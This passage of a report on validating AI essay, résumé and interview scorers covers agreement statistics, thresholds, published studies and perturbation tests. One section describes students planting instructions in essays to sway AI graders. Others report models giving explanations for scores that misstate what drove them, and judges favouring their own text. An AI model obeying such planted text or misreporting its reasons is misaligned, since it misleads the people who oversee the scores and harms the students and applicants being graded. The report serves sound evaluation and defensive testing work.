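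Here the human and the machine differ by one point on 30 essays and never by two, so the top sum is 30. By chance, they would differ by one point on 50 essays and by two on 15, so the bottom sum is 50 + 4 × 15 = 110. QWK is 1 − 30/110, or 0.73.

Exact agreement doesn't show how large the disagreements are. Suppose 8 of the 30 disagreements were between a 1 and a 3, with the same row and column totals. Exact agreement would still be 70%, but the top sum would rise to 22 + 4 × 8 = 54 and QWK would fall to 0.51. A program that gives every essay a 3 can have high agreement within one point, but its QWK is exactly 0 because it does no better than chance.

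QWK also depends on which essays are in the sample. The top sum divided by the number of essays is the average squared difference between the two scores, 0.30 in the example. The bottom sum divided by the same number is the variance of the human scores (0.60) plus the variance of the machine scores (0.50), plus the squared difference between their means (0). If the essays had been more alike, with both variances half as large, the same errors would have produced a QWK of 1 − 0.30/0.55, or 0.45. A vendor could therefore raise its QWK without changing the grader, by adding very bad and very good essays to the sample. The college should ask for results on a representative sample of its own students' essays.

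### Severity, leniency and the standardized mean difference

A rater is lenient if they score the same work higher than other raters do, and severe if they score it lower. The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures how lenient or severe a machine is compared with human raters. It is the mean machine score minus the mean human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores (some researchers use a pooled standard deviation instead). In the 100-essay example, both means are 2, so the SMD is 0.

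QWK does fall when the means differ, but not by much. Uto gives an approximate formula that separates the parts:

QWK ≈ r × 2s<sub>M</sub>s<sub>H</sub> / (s<sub>M</sub>² + s<sub>H</sub>² + (m<sub>M</sub> − m<sub>H</sub>)²)

Here r is the correlation between machine and human scores, s is a standard deviation, m is a mean, and the subscripts stand for machine and human. Suppose the college's grader gives scores that correlate at .80 with the teachers' scores and average half a point higher, and both standard deviations are 1 point (invented figures). QWK is then .80 × 2/2.25, or about .71. Many people would accept that QWK, but the SMD is 0.5, and the grader would place many students in the credit-bearing course whom the teachers would not.

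An SMD of 0 doesn't rule out wrong placements at the cut either. A grader can be lenient with weak essays and severe with strong ones, and the two errors can cancel in the average. Suppose the teachers' average is 2.8 and the grader halves each score's distance from it before rounding (again, invented figures). An essay that the teachers score 4 gets 3.4, which rounds to 3, and the student goes to the preparatory course. How much this matters depends on where the cut is, because scores near the average change least.

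Leniency and compression are easier to fix than poor ranking. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers can reset the mean and spread of machine scores afterwards. They can't reset the correlation with human scores, because it depends on the data, the features and the model. If the grader ranks the essays badly, the college needs a different grader or different instructions.

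### Correcting for rater error

A machine can't match a human rating perfectly unless it also reproduces that rater's accidental errors. The fair target is the true rating, which is the average an essay would get from a very large number of raters. Nobody has that average, but evaluators can estimate how closely the machine would match it by having two people score the same essays.

Suppose machine scores correlate at .75 with single human ratings. They then account for .75² = .56, or 56%, of the variance in those ratings. But if the reliability of a single rating is .70, only 70% of that variance reflects differences in true ratings. The other 30% is rater error, which can't be predicted from the essay. The machine scores therefore account for .56/.70, or about 80%, of the variance in true ratings.

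The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) uses the same idea but also penalises a machine whose scores are too high, too low or wrongly spread. It compares the machine with a lazy alternative, which is to predict the average score for everybody:

PRMSE = 1 − MSE(M, T) / Var(T)

MSE(M, T) is the average squared difference between machine scores and true ratings, and Var(T) is the variance of the true ratings. Perfect prediction gives a PRMSE of 1. Subtracting the variance of the rater error from the average squared difference between machine scores and single human ratings gives an estimate of MSE(M, T). In the 100-essay example, the human ratings have a variance of 0.60. If their reliability is .70, true ratings account for 0.42 of that variance and rater error for 0.18. The average squared difference between machine and human scores is 0.30, so the estimate of MSE(M, T) is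 0.30 − 0.18, or 0.12. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.12/0.42, or about .71.

The correction is sensitive to the reliability figure, and the less the raters agree, the more it raises the machine's result. With the same correlation of .75, a reliability of .80 would mean that the machine explains 70% of true-rating variance, and a reliability of .60 would raise this to 94%. The double-scored sample therefore has to be large enough to give a decent estimate of reliability, and it has to resemble the rest of the essays. In the ETS data that Casabianca and colleagues analysed in 2023, 568 of 11,532 test takers had two human ratings for the task they studied.

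One reported task had a QWK of .86, an SMD of .01 and a PRMSE of only .25. These figures are hard to reconcile. If human and machine scores have the same mean and spread, a QWK of .86 implies a PRMSE of at least .72 when both statistics come from the same ratings. Perhaps the double-scored responses differed from the rest. A reviewer who saw only the QWK and SMD would have approved the task.

The correction has a deeper limit because it treats all disagreement between raters as random error. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project on AI marking at three UK universities, points out that essay markers often disagree because of legitimate differences in academic judgement. If one teacher values an original argument and another values a clear one, their average may not reflect what either of them means by good writing. The true rating is also still an average of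 human ratings, so it includes any prejudice that every rater shares, and a machine that reproduced that prejudice would get a better PRMSE.

### The usual thresholds and what justifies them

The most widely used thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As practitioners usually apply them, there are three:

- The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least .70.
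- Machine-human agreement should be less than .10 below the agreement between two humans. This shortfall is called degradation.
- The SMD should be smaller than .15 in either direction.

Casabianca and colleagues gave the reasoning behind the first threshold in 2023. Squaring a correlation of .70 gives about .50, so the machine accounts for about half of the variance in scores and error accounts for the rest. It isn't obvious why half should be enough. That figure also refers to single human ratings, so its meaning depends on how reliable the raters are. A correlation of .70 means that the machine explains 70% of the variance in true ratings if rater reliability is .70, but only 52% if it is .95. The same threshold is therefore stricter for a programme with less reliable raters, which is the wrong way round.

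The degradation rule partly makes up for this by comparing the machine's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other. If the college's teachers agreed with each other at .90, a grader at .75 would pass the first test but fail the second. But the rule doesn't show whether the human agreement is itself too low. If two teachers agreed at .72, a grader at .70 would pass every test, when it would be more sensible to train the teachers better.

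Williamson and colleagues also wrote their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. When a person also reads every essay, a bad machine score can be caught and the essay sent to another reader. At the invented college, nobody reads the essay after the automated grader does. A vendor that cites .70 as the accepted standard for a grader working alone is using the figure for a purpose that Williamson and colleagues didn't propose.

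A threshold would be easier to defend if someone had worked out what happens to people on either side of it. In the 2023 ETS study, researchers tried this for PRMSE, which has no accepted threshold, using an English test for schoolchildren. They took one written task that the machine scored extremely well (a PRMSE of .986), added noise to the machine's scores, and recalculated every pupil's results. They then repeated this with shortened versions of the test. On the shortest, where the task carried about 9% of the points, the original machine scores put 98.8% of pupils at the same performance level as the human scores did. With enough noise to lower PRMSE to .46, the figure was 90.0%.

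Changes to the machine scores that produced similar PRMSE values didn't always have similar effects on pupils' levels. When the researchers raised all the machine scores until PRMSE was .66, 92.2% of pupils kept their level. When they stretched the spread of the scores until PRMSE was .68, 98.7% did. The study is only about one task, and the other tasks offset much of the error. At the college, the essay carries all of the points, so no other score can offset an error. A threshold that works for one question among twenty would probably be too low there. The college would do better to decide how many wrong placements it will accept and then work out the accuracy it needs.

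### An early test of GPT-4 at ETS

The 2025 paper by Casabianca and colleagues includes one of the first comparisons of a prompted language model with a well-established scoring engine. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers took responses to 14 writing tasks from the GRE (for graduate school applicants), Praxis Core (for future teachers) and the TOEFL. Trained raters and e-rater, ETS's older engine, had already scored the responses. GPT-4 received the question, the rubric and the response, with no scored examples.

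| Test | QWK, GPT-4 and human | QWK, e-rater and human | Correlation between two humans (smaller sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | .76 | .88 | .90 |
| Praxis Core | .67 | .84 | .94 |
| TOEFL | .55 | .60 | .70 |

The older engine, e-rater, agreed with the human ratings more closely than GPT-4 did on all three tests. GPT-4 reached the usual threshold of .70 only on the GRE, and e-rater missed it on the TOEFL, where the human raters also agreed least with each other. GPT-4 also used a narrower range of scores than the human raters. On the GRE and Praxis, its median score was one point higher than the human rating when that rating was 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower when it was 6. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify using GPT-4's scores alone on such high-stakes tests.

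The study's details are somewhat unreliable. The text gives a total of 1,581 responses, but the numbers beside the QWK results add up to 1,172, and another analysis has 1,261. Some results also varied a lot between samples. On the TOEFL, GPT-4's scores correlated at .61 with human ratings in a set of 339 responses, but at .79 with the second rater's scores in a set of 123. The second figure is higher than the correlation between the two human raters, and someone promoting the model could have quoted it alone.

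### Results from 2025 and 2026

Studies since then have had mixed results. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Flodén in which ChatGPT's exam grades correlated strongly with teachers' grades, and a study of doctoral theses in which several models agreed very poorly with human assessors. In a summary of research on essay scoring, Uto reports that smaller models trained on plenty of scored essays still tend to do better than large models that are prompted instead.

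The OpRaise project tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays that 125 students had written for real assessments. It tried 27 sets of instructions for each model and kept the best. Some sets included the rubric, the expected distribution of marks and a warning against giving middling marks. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the human marks and a weighted average of the three models' marks was .61 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .33 at Manchester Metropolitan. The average fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63%, 53% and 35% of essays respectively.

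These results are well below .70, but that threshold isn't quite fair here because human markers of long essays often agree only moderately. OpRaise considered the Cambridge figure close to what two humans would achieve. However, the researchers chose the best instructions using a fifth of the essays and then included those essays in the final results, which probably made the models' agreement with human markers look a little better. The differences between universities are the most useful finding for a buyer, because a vendor that reported only the Cambridge result would have badly misled Manchester Metropolitan about what to expect.

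In August 2026, Kay and colleagues published a study in which AI mostly marked essays higher than humans did. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant each marked 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university under four sets of conditions. The human markers' average was 66.1 out of 100. The AI average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and conditions, by up to 7.3 marks, though one of those differences could have been due to chance. In the eighth, where GPT-5.1 had only the rubric and the essay, its average was 3.6 marks lower than the humans'. The two highest averages came from marking the essays one after another in the same chat. Showing the models some human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, didn't remove the leniency. Because leniency varied with the set-up for both models, the college would have to measure it for the exact set-up it plans to use.

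The AI marks also varied less than the human marks in every combination. The researchers' model predicted that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 marks more from the AI, and one with a human mark of 80 about 13 marks fewer. Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect second marker. Only one person had marked each essay, and the researchers chose essays to cover the range from low to high marks. Some essays got a 50 because the marker was too harsh, and anyone who marked them again would tend to give them more. The study has no second human marks, so it can't show how much of the gap this explains.

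The narrower spread is better evidence of compression, because a second human marker would normally spread marks about as widely as the first. OpRaise also found a narrower spread, with AI marks showing between 47% and 82% of the spread of human marks, depending on the model and the university. A cautious forecaster would compress marks somewhat. According to the 2023 ETS study, PRMSE is highest when the standard deviation of machine scores equals that of human scores multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. A machine whose scores correlate at .75 with human scores should therefore use only three-quarters of the human spread. QWK is highest when the spreads are equal, so a vendor can improve one figure while worsening the other, and the college should ask which one the vendor tuned for.

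Newer models have come out since these studies, so the figures may well understate the results a college could get now. But compression has appeared in models from early GPT-4 to those of 2026, and it persisted despite OpRaise's instructions against it, so any new grader is worth checking for it.

### Is matching human raters enough?

Vendors and some researchers would reject most of these worries. The college already places students based on one teacher's mark. They would argue that if the AI grader agrees with teachers as closely as teachers agree with one another, replacing the teacher leaves students no worse off. They would also consider it unreasonable to hold the grader to a higher standard than the teacher it replaces.

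This argument is right to compare the grader with a tired teacher who has eighty essays to mark, rather than with an ideal judge. If the college has good evidence that its human placements work, much of that evidence could also support a grader whose scores were interchangeable with the teachers' scores. But equal agreement doesn't establish that the scores are interchangeable.

Suppose two teachers' marks agree at a QWK of .70, and a vendor compares its grader with the average of those marks, as many studies do. Uto's formulas give an expected QWK of about .91 for a grader with no error and about .76 for a grader with as much error as one teacher, because the average of two marks is more reliable than a single mark. A vendor that reported .70 as "the same as human agreement" would therefore be selling a grader with more error than a single teacher. In Uto's tests of the formulas on simulated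 scores, the gap between human agreement and the best achievable QWK grew as the raters became less reliable.

The AI grader's errors also affect students differently from teachers' errors. One teacher may be hard on informal language and another on weak conclusions, and it is largely luck which of them reads a student's essay. If the AI grader marks down informal language, every student who writes that way loses marks, in every year that the college uses it. Two systems can therefore have the same average error and still treat people very differently. Adding a second AI grader may not help much, because the models in the OpRaise study seem to share marking tendencies that the human markers don't have. The QWK between each pair of models was above .74, higher than the agreement between their combined marks and those of human markers at any of the three universities.

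One consistent bias in an AI grader is easier to find and correct than the separate habits of forty teachers, but only if somebody looks for it. General leniency shows up in the SMD, but a penalty for informal language may hardly affect any of the figures in this section if only a few students write that way. Finding it requires examining what affects the score and comparing results for different groups of students.

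AI scores can also agree with human ratings for the wrong reasons. In the 2025 ETS study, averaging the GPT-4 and e-rater scores for the TOEFL produced a correlation of .84 with the second human rater, well above the .70 between the two humans. Casabianca and colleagues warned that the high correlation didn't show the scores agreed for appropriate reasons. The essays in such studies come from students who mostly expected a person to read them, so the agreement figures may not hold once students write for a machine.

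The argument can also undervalue a very good grader. If single ratings have a reliability of .70, even a perfect grader would correlate with them at only about .84, and some of its apparent mistakes would be the teachers' mistakes. Agreement figures therefore can't show whether a grader is better than the teachers or slightly worse. To find out, the college could ask a few experienced readers to review the essays on which the grader and a teacher differ by two points or more, without telling them which score came from which. If the readers sided with the grader most of the time, that would be a stronger argument for using it than any QWK. They should also read some essays on which the grader and the teacher agreed, because both can be wrong.

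## Checking what in a person's answer drives the score

High agreement with teachers doesn't show whether an AI grader responds to good arguments or to something else that good writers tend to do, such as writing more. The difference becomes apparent once people learn what the grader rewards. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that if an AI rewards only long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded.

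The invented college's rubric counts grammar only where errors obscure the meaning, so if version 2.1 of the grader takes off a point for misplaced commas, the lost point is construct-irrelevant variance. A grader that checks whether an essay gives reasons, but not whether the reasons are good, has the opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, because it misses much of what the college wants to measure. The two faults often occur together, because a grader that can't recognise a good reason has to base its scores on something else.

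OpRaise found signs of irrelevant influences in the three AI systems it tested on psychology essays. The systems gave slightly higher marks to longer essays and to essays with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more links between ideas. Human marks were almost unrelated to any of these features. Random error in the human marks would weaken such relationships, so it may explain part of the difference. The AI effects were also small, and a correlation doesn't prove that these features caused the higher marks. But the findings give the college a list of features to test.

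Assessing the whole construct takes more work than counting its visible parts. In *Argument chains as a tool to improve automated scoring of argumentative writing*, Flammia, Oyler and colleagues (2026) broke 471 essays by fifth-grade pupils into chains of propositions, including assumptions the pupils hadn't stated, and then rated how acceptable and relevant each proposition was. Language models agreed with human raters almost as closely (a quadratic weighted kappa of .81) as the raters agreed with one another (.84). Most of the discrepancies involved the unstated assumptions.

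### What a reviewer can inspect

In a table, Casabianca and colleagues rank automated scoring systems from most to least transparent, based on how much of the scoring process people can see.

| Kind of system | How it produces a score | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered features | Experts program measures of qualities in the rubric, such as grammar and organisation, and a simple formula combines them to predict human ratings | Every feature and its weight |
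| General language features | Software records which words and phrases appear, and a statistical model uses these records, sometimes thousands of them, to predict human ratings | The features, though few match a line in the rubric and their weights are hard to interpret |
| Embeddings | A language model turns the answer into a long list of numbers, and a second model predicts human ratings from them | The human ratings used in training, but not what the numbers mean |
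| Prompted language model | The model receives instructions and an answer, and generates a score | The instructions, examples and settings |

With engineered features, a reviewer can see when one of them counts for too much. But a feature's name may be misleading. In a list of features, a hypothetical one called "development" would look reasonable even if it only counted paragraphs.

The college's grader is a prompted language model, so the reviewer can see very little of how it works. Some tools highlight the words that most influenced a model's output, but Casabianca and colleagues caution that these explanations aren't always useful and also need to be evaluated. The reviewer therefore has to rely mostly on comparing the grader's inputs with its outputs.

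### Comparing the grader with the rubric

The reviewer first compares the system with the rubric, line by line. If the system uses engineered features, the reviewer looks for rubric lines that no feature measures and features that no rubric line calls for. If it is a prompted model, the reviewer checks its instructions against the rubric in the same way. If the vendor's standard instructions included "reward sophisticated vocabulary" (another invented example), the college would be instructing the model to add construct-irrelevant variance to the scores.

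The college should check "supports a position" first, because scorers have to interpret it. *Validation of automated scoring for learning progression-aligned Next Generation Science Standards* traces machine errors to particular elements of scientific argument in middle-school pupils' answers to 19 questions. The greatest threats to validity came from rubrics that human scorers had to interpret and from questions that called for more sophisticated arguments. The machines in that study were older systems that learned from human scores, and a current language model may interpret rubrics better.

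Matching instructions don't show that the model follows them, so the next step is for experts to annotate scored answers, explaining what score each one deserves and why. Casabianca and colleagues recommend doing this at every score level. A random sample of 60 essays might include only one or two that got a 6, so the college would do better to choose ten from each level. The teachers should write their notes before they see the grader's scores, because it is easy to find reasons for a score they have already seen.

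They should also read the essays on which the grader and a human differed most. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, first asked language models to mark writing on a fixed scale. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that the models made big, inexplicable errors even when the overall statistics were good.

### Changing one thing at a time

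Annotation can show that a score is defensible, but not what caused it. To find the cause, the college can run a perturbation test, which means copying an essay, changing one thing and scoring both versions. Some changes should affect the score and others shouldn't.

| Change to the essay | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Correct small grammar slips that don't obscure the meaning | Stay the same |
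| Add 100 words that repeat points already made | Stay the same or fall |
| Replace plain words with rarer synonyms | Stay the same |
| Mention that the writer captains the rowing team | Stay the same |
| Replace a relevant reason with an equally fluent irrelevant one | Fall |

Suppose the college takes 100 essays that the grader scored 3, corrects only the small grammar slips, and rescores them. Nineteen now get a 4. When the college rescores unedited copies of the same essays, four get a 4 because the model's output varies a little (these figures are invented). The slips therefore probably kept about 15 of the 100 students out of the credit-bearing course, even though small grammar slips shouldn't count under the rubric.

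It is hard to change only one thing in an answer. Correcting a comma may make a sentence clearer, so teachers should compare both versions of some answers without knowing which is which. If a language model makes the edits, it may add its own style, so people should do some of the editing.

When an AI judge compares two answers, testers can also vary the order of the answers, which should be irrelevant. In an early test, No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, make 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order changed 23% of its decisions. The company's human judges picked the story on the left 51% of the time over about 37 million decisions.

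Wording is sometimes relevant in an interview, because clear communication may be part of the job. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested the effect of wording with 540 AI-generated interview answers, each in a standard, conversational and concise version. One system in the study made a recommendation only if all three versions led to the same one. In the final test of 216 answers, this rule held back 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made. Ten of them agreed with the reference judgments, so the rule mostly blocked recommendations that appeared correct, though the reference judgments came partly from AI.

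Alsayed's more useful contribution is to separate missing evidence from negative evidence. An applicant who doesn't mention checking a customer's order may still check orders, so the omission doesn't justify the same low mark as a description of bad practice. Testers can find out whether a scorer treats the two alike by deleting a detail from one copy of an answer and contradicting it in another.

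### Résumé pairs with a known right answer

Perturbation tests don't need human scores if the tester knows which version should be rated higher. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test nine language models. They collected 186 job descriptions, used AI to list the required and preferred qualifications in each, and generated a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They made weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. The better résumé in each pair therefore had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus at least one more.

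The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding details that shouldn't matter, including signals of race and gender. The models could pick either candidate or decline to choose, and declining was the right response for these pairs. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

The table gives results for six of the models. The ranges are there because two different AI models wrote the résumés. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

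| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

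Most errors came from declining to choose a candidate. For the median model, only 7% of errors were picks of the weaker candidate, though for Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 65%. A test needs both kinds of pair, because a model that always declined would get 100% in the last column. Llama 3.3 70B did well there partly because it declined so often. A firm that opens only the top 60 of 900 résumés can't let its screener decline, so it would also have to test the model when it is forced to choose.

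All of these models now have successors, and the larger and newer models in the study generally did better, so a current screener would probably make fewer mistakes. But the task was easier than real screening. When the researchers used real résumés from Reddit and edited them in the same way, the share of correct picks fell by 9 percentage points on average, and by 6 points for nurse practitioner jobs.

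Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct picks "criterion validity", but testers normally use that term for how well scores predict an outcome such as job performance. The study measured whether a screener detects the qualifications in a job description, which is part of the scoring inference, but not whether people with those qualifications do the job better. The researchers say that good results are necessary for a valid screener but not sufficient. The method is still practical for a buyer, who can run it on its own job descriptions without hiring records.

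### Do AI judges prefer AI-written text?

Many applicants now use AI to write their résumés, and employers use AI to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had each model write a summary paragraph from the rest of the résumé, then asked the same model to choose between its own summary and the original. They measured bias as the probability that the model picked its own summary minus the probability that it picked the human one. The larger models had a bias of between 67 and 82 percentage points after adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features. A model with a bias of 82 points would pick its own summary in 91 of 100 evenly matched pairs.

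The AI summaries may have been better in ways the adjustments didn't capture. To check this, the researchers recruited 18 people online to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three models they tested this way still picked their own summaries even when people preferred the human one. This is some evidence against the quality explanation, but the check was fairly small, with only three people judging each set of pairs. A difference in quality also matters less for hiring than for essay grading, because even a better summary is irrelevant to the construct if the job involves little writing.

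At least part of "self-preference" could be a preference for a style that many AI models share, so the name may not be quite right, either. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The models compared only résumé summaries, so the advantage might shrink if they read whole résumés. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63% when they told the model to ignore who wrote the text or added votes from smaller models. Because the study used models from 2024 and earlier, a buyer should repeat it with the model it plans to use.

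The college's students write their placement essays under supervision and without AI, but they could submit AI text as practice drafts. The college would then need to know whether a higher score meant a better draft. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) offers a useful design for checking this. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of them probably written by AI, and the researchers used these ratings to weight a language model's scores on seven dimensions of quality. With both kinds of essay, researchers can check whether AI writing raises the model's scores more than the officers' ratings.

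A high score for AI-written work may also be correct under the rubric. The college then has to decide what the rubric should reward. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) asks which writing skills people should still value when AI is part of the process. Whatever the college decides, it shouldn't use the scores to detect cheating. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study with a Korean writing rubric, cautions that its scores provide no basis for accusing an individual student of using AI.

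### Unusual and manipulative answers

A system that scores ordinary essays well may still fail on unusual ones. Casabianca and colleagues want evidence on answers that are off topic, in the wrong language or copied from the question. The system should either give these answers the low scores they deserve or send them to a person. The most informative test for the college is probably a good essay written for a different prompt. Such an essay lacks only relevance, so a 5 would show that relevance hardly affects the grader's scores. The college should also try a memorised template with a few words from the prompt inserted.

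Language models may also treat text in an answer as an instruction, so a student could include a passage addressed to the grader. Casabianca and colleagues found that this worked on some models but not others. In No More Marking's test of the 2024 model, planted text reversed the verdict on two children's stories. Newer models may resist this better, but the result depends on the exact model and instructions, so the college has to test its own set-up and repeat the test for each new version. It should keep the test passages confidential.

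Applicants can manipulate an interview simply by exaggerating. This is one form of what psychologists call impression management, people's efforts, honest or not, to control how others see them. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study in which an AI interview scorer rated applicants who stretched the truth as highly as those who earnestly described the same qualifications. People who watched the videos generally gave the exaggerators lower ratings. If an interview scorer behaves like this, its "customer focus" score partly measures willingness to exaggerate. The human evaluators may not have been measuring the right thing either, since they gave their highest ratings to applicants who seemed authentic, and some people are better than others at seeming authentic.

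### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A prompted model can explain its score, but the explanation may not be an accurate record of how it reached that score. Casabianca and colleagues recommend that experts evaluate these explanations and compare them with their own annotations. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) describes a way to automate part of this by converting each explanation into numbers and calculating how similar the explanations are. But two explanations can be similar just because both paraphrase the rubric.

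A model generates its explanation as more text, which can be plausible whether or not it describes what affected the score. If the model gives the score first, the explanation can't have contributed to it. If the explanation comes first, it may influence the score, but so may the essay's length or a planted passage that the explanation leaves out. In No More Marking's test, for example, the model justified its reversed verdict by discussing spelling, grammar and organisation, and didn't mention the planted text. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes justified a choice between equal candidates by citing "better formatting" even though the two résumés had similar formatting.

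Requiring quotations only partly solves this. Alsayed's system used software to check that each quotation appeared in the applicant's answer but, as Alsayed notes, this check doesn't show that the quotation supports the judgment.

Teachers' explanations can be unreliable too, and Christodoulou has suggested that human markers may be as much of a black box as AI. Explanations are still useful as hypotheses to test. If the grader's explanation for a lost point is that the essay's main claim had no evidence, the college can add evidence and rescore the essay. If the scores of several such essays don't change, the stated reason probably wasn't why the essays lost points.

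### No More Marking's evidence from schools

No More Marking now uses AI judges alongside human ones, and has published some of the most extensive evidence from actual use. Its judges decide which of two pieces of writing is better, and the company combines many of these decisions into a scale. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports a total of nearly half a million pieces of writing so far.

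Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's education director and chief executive, argue that the AI judges reward the same things as human judges. The AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of creative writing comparisons, while two humans agree on about 85%. Pupils' results also correlate about as strongly from one assessment to the next when AI does the judging as when humans do. In Australian schools, the AI scores showed the expected pattern of fast early progress that later slows.

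These findings are encouraging, but they don't rule out irrelevant influences. Children probably write more as they get older, and those who write a lot one year probably do so the next, so an AI that relied partly on length could produce similar results. Christodoulou's reading of the largest disagreements is better evidence. Most came from humans who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. But reading disagreements can't reveal a feature that misleads people and AI alike.

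Christodoulou also couldn't think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges. This was one expert's informal attempt to fool a product the company sells, and the company still listed formal adversarial tests as future work. The company does, however, have people look at every piece of writing twice, a safeguard the college lacks.

The company found that its main remaining problem is in transcription, before the judging begins. When AI transcribes a pupil's handwriting, it sometimes improves the writing by adding sense that wasn't there. The AI judge may then score the transcript correctly and still give the pupil the wrong score. Zhao and Wei (2026) make a similar point in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, that a hiring system's final score can hide failures at earlier stages. An employer whose interview scorer transcribes speech should therefore check some transcripts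 against the recordings.

### What would break the college's scoring link

The college should decide which results would count as failure before it runs the tests. It might say that the scoring inference fails if any irrelevant edit moves more than 5 in 100 essays from a 3 to a 4, beyond the number that change on simple rescoring. It might also say that the inference fails if replacing relevant reasons with irrelevant ones leaves most scores unchanged, or if any planted instruction raises a score. (These limits are invented, and the college would have to justify them by how many wrong placements it can accept.)

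By that standard, version 2.1 fails, because correcting small grammar slips changed about 15 in 100 scores. A QWK of .80 with the teachers wouldn't alter that result. The teachers may well penalise the same slips, which would help explain the agreement, so the college should have them mark some of the edited pairs too. If they do penalise the slips, the college has to retrain them or rewrite the rubric to include grammar. If they don't, the vendor can change the grader's instructions, but the college then has to repeat the tests because the grader is a new version.

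## Checking that the score would repeat on another task, run or model version

Even if the vendor fixes the college's grader so that small grammar slips no longer affect its scores, a student who gets a 4 might have got a 3 on a different essay question. The generalization inference depends on how close one score is to the student's average over all comparable tasks and scorings. The college needs the score to reflect that average because the course will require papers on many topics.

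Chance can affect an AI score in at least five ways. The student draws one question from the pool of 12. The model may score the same essay differently on another run. The vendor chose one wording of the instructions when another would have expressed the rubric equally well. The essay arrives in a particular format, such as a PDF or typed text. The student applies while the vendor is using a particular version of the model. Vendors can check variation between runs most easily, by scoring the same essays again, but consistent results don't show that the scores would stay the same with another question, wording, format or model version.

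### Splitting the variance by source

Classical test theory combines all of these sources of error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates them, so a tester can see which source contributes most error and what would reduce it.

Imagine that every student writes on several tasks and the model scores every essay in several runs. Four kinds of variance then affect how students compare with one another:

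- Person variance is the real difference between students' long-run averages.
- Person-by-task variance arises because some students do better on one topic and others on another.
- Person-by-run variance arises when a run favours some students on all their essays, as might happen if the model reads a student's essays in one chat.
- Residual variance is everything else, such as one essay getting a lucky score in one run.

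The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in students' average scores that comes from real differences between them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formula for human raters. With runs in place of raters, it is

Eρ² = σ²<sub>p</sub> / (σ²<sub>p</sub> + σ²<sub>pt</sub>/n<sub>t</sub> + σ²<sub>pr</sub>/n<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>ptr,e</sub>/(n<sub>t</sub>n<sub>r</sub>))

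where σ² is a variance, p, t and r stand for persons, tasks and runs, e is unexplained error, and n is the number of tasks or runs that go into each student's average. Averaging over more tasks shrinks the person-by-task term, but averaging over more runs leaves it as it was.

Suppose the college finds a person variance of .50, a person-by-task variance of .30, a person-by-run variance of .05 and a residual of .15 (invented figures).

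| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one run | .50 / (.50 + .30 + .05 + .15) | .50 |
| One task, ten runs | .50 / (.50 + .30 + .005 + .015) | .61 |
| Three tasks, one run each | .50 / (.50 + .10 + .05 + .05) | .71 |
| Three tasks, ten runs each | .50 / (.50 + .10 + .005 + .005) | .82 |

Extra runs of the model help, but they can't replace a second task because they don't show how the student would have written about something else. Even with unlimited runs, the reliability of a score from one task would never exceed .50/.80, or about .63, while two tasks with one run each would already give .65.

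The same figures show how a vendor could unintentionally mislead the college. If the vendor scored each essay twice and correlated the two sets of scores, the correlation would be .80, because the person-by-task variance is the same in both runs and looks like real differences between students. Scores on two different tasks in separate runs would correlate at only .50.

Another weakness of the college's actual arrangement is that students write on different questions. If some are harder, students who draw them lose marks through bad luck. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends the dependability coefficient when a fixed level such as a cut score matters. This figure is stricter because it also counts differences in difficulty as error. If these differences had a variance of .05 (also invented), the college's figure for one task and one run would fall from .50 to .50/1.05,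 or .48.

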